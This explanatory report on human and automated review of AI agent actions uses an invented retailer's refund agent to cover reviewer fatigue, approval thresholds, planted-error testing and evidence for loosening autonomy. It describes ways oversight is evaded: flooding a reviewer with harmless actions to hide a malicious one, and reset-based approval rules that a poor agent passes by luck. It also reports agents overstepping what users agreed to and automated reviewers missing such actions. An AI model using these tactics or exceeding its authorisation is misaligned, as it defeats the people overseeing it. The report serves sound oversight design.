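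In the smaller group, paying closer attention might not have helped. A prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in the file run. The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people post about lost files and not about the prompts they answered correctly. Zhong and colleagues also counted 83 reports of a weakness that had not yet harmed anyone.

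Their own remedy is a file system that asks users less often and later, by holding an agent's changes in a separate area until the user has reviewed them together. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, and users had to step in less. The retailer could do the same by holding refunds until the end of the day and showing the reviewer all of them at once. She might then notice that thirty claims use the same wording, which she would probably miss if they reached her one at a time. However, customers would have to wait until evening for their money.

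### A model in which more review does harm

If reviewers tire, asking them to review more actions could make a company less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) worked out when this would happen, using 125 actions a coding agent might take, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or a block. Software scored each action for risk, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer.

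The simulated reviewer stops every dangerous action she reviews until she reaches her capacity. After that, each further review lowers her chance of stopping one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. Sending her more actions leaves fewer dangerous ones unreviewed, but beyond her capacity she also misses more of the ones she reviews.

| Reviews before she tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if she reviews everything |
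|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan simulated the reviewer and chose the rate at which it tires. Turan says that the result follows from that choice. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a real one can rest during breaks and after work. The figures for dangerous actions are high partly because Turan chose hard cases that the scoring software handled badly.

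The result depends on the order and mix of requests as well as on fatigue. Suppose the retailer's reviewer tired in the same way after 25 reviews and received 100 requests a day, each equally likely to be wrong. She would stop about 56% of the wrong requests if she reviewed all 100, but about 44% if she reviewed only the first 50 and the rest went through. Even when exhausted, she catches a fifth of the wrong requests she reviews, so under this assumption reviewing more requests always helps a little.

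Sending more requests to review does harm only when the extra requests are less important than the others and use up attention the others need. The retailer would therefore gain by removing $340 refunds from the queue, but not by removing requests at random. Kodathala and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own simulation of approval prompts. The best policy depended on how much fatigue they assumed, and fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were important.

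An attacker could also tire a reviewer on purpose. Turan simulated an attacker who hid a malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. At the retailer, accomplices could file dozens of honest-looking claims above $333 shortly before a false claim for $3,000. Reviewing the largest claims first would defeat this, but customers with smaller claims would wait longer.

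Rest would not undo every effect of constant reviewing. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise automation lose practice at the work and so become worse at judging it. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them ways to keep their skills. Their paper reviews decades of research on automation but does not test these remedies on people who approve agents' actions. Rotation is still cheap enough for the retailer to try. A reviewer who spends half her week answering customers will see many genuine photographs of cracked kettles, which should help her recognise fake ones.

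### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows code review at a mid-sized software firm through a surge in volume. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a colleague normally reads before it takes effect. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

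The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each person had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Software reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect from people with twice the work and no more time, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

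On two measures, the checks kept up as volume tripled, with no visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a common sign that something faulty got through, fell slightly. Engineers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature.

But He and colleagues warn that these measures leave out service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain, and that a growing total lowers the share of reversals. A reversal also requires somebody to notice the fault, and people were reading less of the code. Overpayments are harder to notice than faulty software, which tends to break in use, because overpaid customers seldom complain. A retailer that cut back its reviews and saw no rise in reported errors would therefore learn very little about whether actual errors had risen.

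Waiting times followed the pattern of an overloaded queue. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took 66 hours or more from start to finish. That figure later fell because more changes went through without human comment, not because people reviewed faster. Among changes that received a comment, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge. The company had in effect loosened its tiers as volume grew, partly by letting software approve some changes alone.

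The study by He and colleagues covers one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, where reviewers were checking code. JumpCloud's surveys suggest that other companies are also dropping human review before high-risk actions, but the surveys didn't measure losses before or after the change. A retailer considering the same step would need to compare wrong payments before and after it, which the study doesn't do.

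### Letting software do the reviewing

Companies that make coding agents have responded to the volume of approval prompts by having another model handle most of them. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In separate tests, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

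With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overstepping could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, so a newer model might do better.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its automated reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic calls the reviewer a substantial improvement for people who had switched approvals off, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every prompt carefully. The company doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful human review where the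 stakes are high.

Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. OpenAI says that its coding agent, Codex, stops for human approval about 200 times less often with automated review. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The automated reviewer approved 713, and 3 of the 7 it refused led to a question to the user.

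These numbers measure how much less often users are interrupted, not safety. A reviewer that approved everything would interrupt nobody and score better on all of them. OpenAI says its reviewer did well in tests on dangerous actions, and Gomes and McPeak describe a test set of 6,122 labelled actions, but their article gives no miss rate. A company choosing such a product should ask how many known bad actions it was tested on and how many it stopped.

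For the invented retailer, software may be most useful below the $333 threshold, where no person reviews refunds. If it performed as well on refunds as Anthropic's software did on code, it would flag about 299 of the 360 wrong refunds among the 18,000 small ones each month, along with 71 correct ones. It would send these 370 to an employee instead of refusing them, and reviewing them would take 25 hours and cost $1,480. If the employee stopped 80% of the wrong ones, the retailer would save about $10,800, less the cost of running the software. Even software that found only a fifth of the wrong refunds would pay for the employee's time, as long as it raised few false alarms.

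The employee's task would also become easier because wrong refunds would no longer be rare among those she checks. About four in five of the flagged refunds would be wrong, compared with one in fifty in the ordinary queue.

But automated review may work less well for refunds than for code. Anthropic's reviewer compares an action with what the user asked for, both of which are on record, but there is often no record of whether a kettle arrived cracked. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may also accept the same false claim, as seems to have happened in Project Vend. The retailer should test the reviewer on refunds known to be wrong before relying on it.

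### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The company can measure the catch rate of a human or model reviewer by planting requests it knows to be wrong. Airports test their X-ray screeners this way, adding images of weapons to scans of real luggage. The retailer could plant 50 false claims a month among its 2,000 genuine requests. The false claims should look like any other request to the reviewer, and the gateway should block payment on any that are approved.

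If the reviewer stopped 40 of the 50, her estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a plausible range of 67% to 89%. The tests would take her a little over three hours a month, at a cost of $200, and would lengthen the average wait from 24 minutes to about 27. Rechecking refunds she has already approved would be a much slower way to estimate her catch rate, because only about 8 of nearly 2,000 are wrong. Rechecking 500 of them would find about two errors.

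Planted errors can also reveal reviewer fatigue, which an acceptance rate cannot. The retailer could compare the catch rate in the first and second halves of a shift, or on quiet and busy days. One month is too short for this, but after a year, with about 300 planted claims from each half of the shift, a fall from 80% to 70% would be unlikely to be chance. If the rate fell only on busy days, the retailer would know it needed more reviewers or fewer requests. If the rate were low all day, a better screen or training would be more likely to help.

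If the planted claims are cruder than real fraud, the measured catch rate will be too high. Reviewers will also soon learn to recognise a test that reuses the same photograph. The best source of planted claims is past refunds that turned out to be wrong, with the names and details changed. Even these leave out the kinds of fraud that the retailer has never discovered, so it still has to recheck some approved refunds. Planting 50 claims also more than doubles the share of wrong requests, from 2% to 4.4%, which may make the reviewer more alert than usual.

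A reviewer could pass every test by refusing everyone. The retailer should therefore also recheck refusals, which takes little time because there are few. At the invented rates, the reviewer refuses about 32 wrong requests and 39 correct ones a month, so more than half of the customers she turns away are owed their money.

Reviewers should know that some requests are tests, but not which ones. A manager who punishes every missed test gives them a reason to refuse doubtful claims. The manager will learn more by checking what the reviewer saw on the screen and how many other requests were waiting.

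## Deciding when to loosen or tighten the tiers

An agent should be free to take an action alone once its mistakes are so rare that reviews no longer pay for themselves. A company can find that error rate by rearranging the break-even formula:

acceptable error rate = review cost ÷ (amount × catch rate × share not recovered)

With the hypothetical figures for the retailer, the acceptable error rate for a $500 refund is about 1.3%. To raise its threshold from $333 to $500, the retailer needs evidence that fewer than 1.3% of the requests between those amounts are wrong.

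### How many clean cases are enough

If an employee checks n independent cases and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. This is known as the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of finding no errors when the true error rate is p, equal to 5% and solving for p. After 300 cases without an error, the error rate could still plausibly be 1%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 such cases.

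Suppose the retailer has a second agent that sends suppliers eight bank transfers a week, each for $50,000. The retailer can't recover a wrong transfer, a 40-minute review costs $40, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. On these invented figures, the acceptable error rate is 0.1%, so the agent would need 3,000 clean transfers, which would take more than seven years. The retailer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Even at a 0.1% error rate, the agent would have about a one in three chance of losing $50,000 in any year.

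The refund agent issues 3,000 small refunds in five days, so a clean record can justify loosening approval for common small actions far sooner than for rare, serious ones. But a refund counts as evidence only if someone checks it. At 360 sampled refunds a month, checking 3,000 would take more than eight months.

Refunds don't need so strict a bound. For the $500 threshold, 225 cases without an error would be enough. But an agent with a 1% error rate, which is accurate enough for that threshold, would get through 225 cases without an error only about one time in ten. The retailer should therefore check more cases and tolerate a few errors. The upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7 ÷ n with one error and about 6.3 ÷ n with two.

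Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, concludes that a company's own record, even a spotless one, can never justify loosening the limits on some rare, serious actions. Tests in a simulated payment system are a poor substitute for that record. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that such evidence is specific to the environment that produced it. A simulation with invented suppliers contains no real fraudsters. The retailer would do better to change the action, for example by scheduling each transfer for the next day so that an employee can still cancel it.

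### Ten approvals in a row

Some companies stop requiring approval for an action after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that such a record cannot rule out an error rate of 25.9%. An agent that was wrong one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of ten clean cases in a row, though this doesn't mean the next action has a one in four chance of being wrong. Taneja and Weber, whose employer sells controls for agents, propose requiring longer runs of clean approvals.

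| Highest acceptable error rate | Example | Clean approvals needed in a row | Average approvals to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Editing documentation | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | Ordinary shell commands | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | Changing business logic | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | None assigned | 598 | 3,807 |

The numbers in the last column are so much larger because every rejection resets the count to zero. They are also for an agent that is wrong at exactly the acceptable rate. An agent that was wrong 1% of the time would need only about 81 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row.

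A more serious flaw is that resetting the count lets a poor agent keep trying until it is lucky. An agent that was wrong 10% of the time, twice the acceptable rate, would reach 59 correct in a row after about 5,000 approvals on average, or two and a half months at the retailer's 2,000 reviews a month. A company should instead decide in advance how many cases to check, then count every error among them.

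The cases should also cover different conditions. Taneja and Weber note that an agent's repeated actions are related, so the numbers they give are minimums. A thousand refunds from a quiet month under one returns policy are weak evidence of how the agent will handle refunds in the weeks after a holiday.

### Why approvals are weaker evidence than outcomes

An approval is evidence that the agent was right only if the reviewer checked the request. If a reviewer stops 32 of the retailer's 40 wrong requests a month, the agent's error rate appears to be 1.6%, but if the reviewer stops only 8, it appears to be 0.4%. If the retailer put 0.4% into the break-even formula and still assumed an 80% catch rate, the reviewer's carelessness would raise the threshold from $333 to $1,667.

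Taneja and Weber acknowledge that, even with a good reviewer, the record shows how the agent performs under review, whereas the company needs to know how it would perform alone. Verified outcomes are better evidence. For example, the retailer can check whether the warehouse received the returned kettle, or whether the courier has a signature for a parcel that the customer reported missing.

Jarmak recommends a separate record for each type of action, since hundreds of clean service restarts are not evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords. The record should include requests that reviewers refused or never answered, and anything they changed. If a reviewer approves every refund but first corrects the amount, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent would still get the amount wrong without review. Jarmak also describes a practitioner's proposal to let an agent take an action without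 approval once reviewers approve about 95% of requests unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports that number.

An approval step may also protect less than the company thinks. Hsu and colleagues argue that if approvals are a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than the policy allows. They suggest checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject requests, and how good their reviews are in a sample.

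### Learning tiers from what people approve

Roitman (2026) suggests in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that an agent could learn its tiers from its user's behaviour. For example, if a user always approves web searches, the agent would stop asking about them.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations, then trained software to predict each person's answers. Its predictions were correct 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when only high-confidence predictions were counted. Accuracy was 66.9% without any of a person's earlier decisions, and including one to four of them raised it by 10.8 points.

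These scores measure agreement with the user, but Wu and colleagues found that participants often allowed too much or too little. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action themselves let through 40% of the overreaching ones. Software that copied their decisions perfectly would let through the same actions without showing anyone a prompt.

High agreement is also easy to achieve when most requests are good. The retailer's reviewer refuses only about 71 of 2,000 requests a month, so software that approved everything would agree with her 96% of the time and stop no wrong refunds.

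Learning approval rules from users' habits makes sense where the user's preference is the standard and a mistake does little harm, as with web searches. Whether a refund is right depends on the returns policy, regardless of what the reviewer usually does. For refunds, learned habits could help in choosing which actions to investigate first, but the decision to stop requiring approval should depend on verified outcomes.

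### Events that should reopen a tier

Evidence about an agent goes out of date when the agent or its surroundings change. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes by risk.

| Risk | Examples of changes | Checks before release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor wording of instructions, logging | Automated tests |
| Medium | New tool connection, restructured instructions, model settings | Automated tests and a colleague's review |
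| High | New model, new category of tool, more autonomy, changed safeguards | Automated tests and approval by a technical lead and a business owner |

AWS also recommends testing every quarter whether the company can restore the previous version. It warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies, so it asks for little checking of minor edits. But minor edits can be hard to recognise. Changing "60 days" to "30 days" alters one character of the agent's instructions but may affect 1,000 refunds a month. The retailer should treat any edit that changes who gets paid as high-risk, however short.

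AWS's list covers changes that the company makes to its agent, but the error rate and recoveries can also change for outside reasons.

| Event | The retailer's response |
|---|---|
| New model | Run the old and new models on the same past refunds, then sample more heavily after the switch |
| New tool, such as store credit | Treat its effects as unrecoverable until someone has graded them |
| New customer group | Review its refunds until it has an error rate of its own |
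| Changed refund policy | Review every refund on which the old and new policies disagree |
| At least 12 errors in a monthly sample of 360 | Look for a common cause and tighten the tier for the refunds affected |
| Lost recovery path | Recalculate the threshold before the agent's next payment |

The last event is easy to miss because the agent's behavior stays the same. If customers became able to spend store credit as soon as it arrived, the retailer would recover none of it, and the right threshold for credit would drop from $2,500 to $250.

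Financial supervisors began to address reassessment in October 2026, when the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, published its final recommendations on AI. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the recommendations call for assessing risks at the start "and thereafter", because an agent's actions can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the same document, adds that firms should define the conditions that trigger human approval and adapt their oversight as they learn from use.

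In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, issued a framework for its examiners. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that validating a system once may not be enough if model updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications can change its behavior. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that the framework also raises the question of whether suppliers must warn a bank before changing how their AI works. A retailer that rents its model needs the same warning, or it won't know that its evidence about the agent no longer applies. The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and none of these accounts mentions an error rate at which a bank should withdraw an agent's authority.

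### Tightening faster than loosening

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that software should automatically reduce an agent's autonomy when its work gets worse, but that only a person should be able to increase it. This is sensible for refunds, because an agent given too much autonomy can lose money for months before anyone notices, whereas tightening by mistake leads to some unnecessary reviews.

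The proposed rule allows loosening only if reviewers corrected the agent less often than they did three assessment periods earlier. An agent that reviewers have never corrected would never qualify, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. It would be better to test whether the agent's error rate is acceptable than whether it has improved.

Automatic tightening can also overwhelm reviewers. If the share of wrong refunds rose from 2% to 6%, the retailer's break-even threshold would fall to about $111. If a tenth of its small refunds were above that amount, its reviewer would get 1,800 more requests a month, which would take 120 hours to review, but has only 27 hours to spare. The retailer should therefore tighten only the group where the errors are, if it can identify one, and arrange in advance for other employees to help.

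Changing a threshold after every good or bad week would confuse staff, and the changes would mostly reflect chance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a waiting period before restoring an agent's authority. One costly refund isn't a reason to tighten a threshold, since the retailer's reviewer misses about eight wrong refunds in a normal month.

### Who gains from loosening

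Suppose the customer service manager raises the threshold to $600 without new evidence, and 1,000 refunds a month averaging $450 no longer need review. Her department saves 67 hours and $4,000 a month. The retailer loses another $5,400 a month to wrong refunds, but the loss comes out of the finance department's budget, and the wrong refunds look like ordinary ones until somebody checks them. The manager can therefore truthfully report a saving even though the company is $1,400 a month worse off.

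This incentive might explain part of the fall in human review that JumpCloud found, but better agents might also explain part of it, and the survey can't show how much each contributed. The retailer can reduce the incentive by charging estimated losses to the department that chooses the threshold, or by giving the decision to someone responsible for both costs.

### The case for loosening sooner

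Keeping the tiers too strict also costs money. If the refund agent's error rate fell to 1%, reviewing all 2,000 large refunds would cost $8,000 a month and save only $7,200. If each delay also cost the retailer $2 and each wrongful refusal $50, the reviews would lose it nearly $7,000 a month. Wrong requests would also be harder for a reviewer to spot because they would be rarer.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) proposes measuring the burden of strictness by the number of extra reviews needed to avoid one error. At a 2% error rate, the retailer needs about 63 reviews, costing $250, to stop one wrong refund, and at 1% it needs 125, costing $500. A manager can use these figures to judge whether the errors are worth stopping.

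Zhong and colleagues concluded that unnecessary requests also encourage people to approve without reading. To measure how many interruptions a looser policy could remove, Taneja and Weber had an agent follow 53 sets of published instructions and counted 170 commands that their software held or blocked. Allowing ordinary commands would have removed 145 of these interruptions. The other 25 involved types of action that their policy never exempts, such as downloading a program and running it immediately. They tested only one agent and did not measure whether any of the 145 commands would have caused harm.

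Payments executives also expect agents to gain authority by showing that they perform well. PYMNTS reports in its summary of the October interviews that employees assess how well software performs before expanding its permissions. In PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026), Matt Pearce of i2c expects people to keep reviewing high-stakes exceptions for another three to five years. The published accounts don't specify how many cases an agent must handle correctly before it gains authority, so the requirement could be 3,000 verified outcomes or a few weeks of good performance.

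The argument for loosening is strongest for frequent actions whose outcomes are easy to verify. Operators can loosen approval for some actions and keep it for others. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that lets agents edit files in a user's project without asking, but always requires approval to submit a computing job. Its developers have not yet moved any type of action to full autonomy.

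### A review record for the refund agent

The retailer could begin with refunds for goods that its warehouse has received, because an employee can check each refund against the warehouse scan and the order date in about a minute. All figures in this record are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Card refunds of $333 to $500 for goods the warehouse has received; about 200 a month, averaging $400 |
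| Decision | Move from "wait for approval" to "act alone" on 1 March |
| Evidence | 600 requests from the past three months, including refused and expired ones, checked against warehouse and order records; 2 were wrong |
| Error rate | 0.33%, with a 95% upper bound of 1.05%; the acceptable rate is 1.3% |
| Agent tested | Model version, instructions and tools in use on 1 February |
| Expected monthly effect | $800 less in reviews, $160 more in losses and $100 for sampling |
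| Other limits | Daily cap stays at $45,000; the limit per customer rises to $500 for these refunds |
| Owner | A named finance manager, who answers for both review costs and losses |
| Expiry date | 31 August; the threshold returns to $333 unless the owner renews it on new evidence |
| Condition that reverses it | At least 3 errors in a monthly sample of 100, or a change to the model, tools, returns policy or warehouse scan |
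| Highest threshold the owner may set | $1,000 |

Checking the 600 requests costs $600, which the retailer recovers in a little over a month. If each check took four minutes, the 600 checks would cost $2,400, and monthly sampling would cost $400 instead of $100. The retailer would then gain only $240 a month, or $1,440 before the decision expired. This is less than the $2,400 spent on checks, so it would do better to keep the current threshold.

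The expiry date matters because, as *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) observes, an agent's authority only ever grows unless something makes it lapse. The same paper also recommends a ceiling that no evidence can raise. If someone falsified the warehouse scans, the retailer might keep renewing and raising the threshold, but the agent still could not pay a refund above $1,000 without approval.
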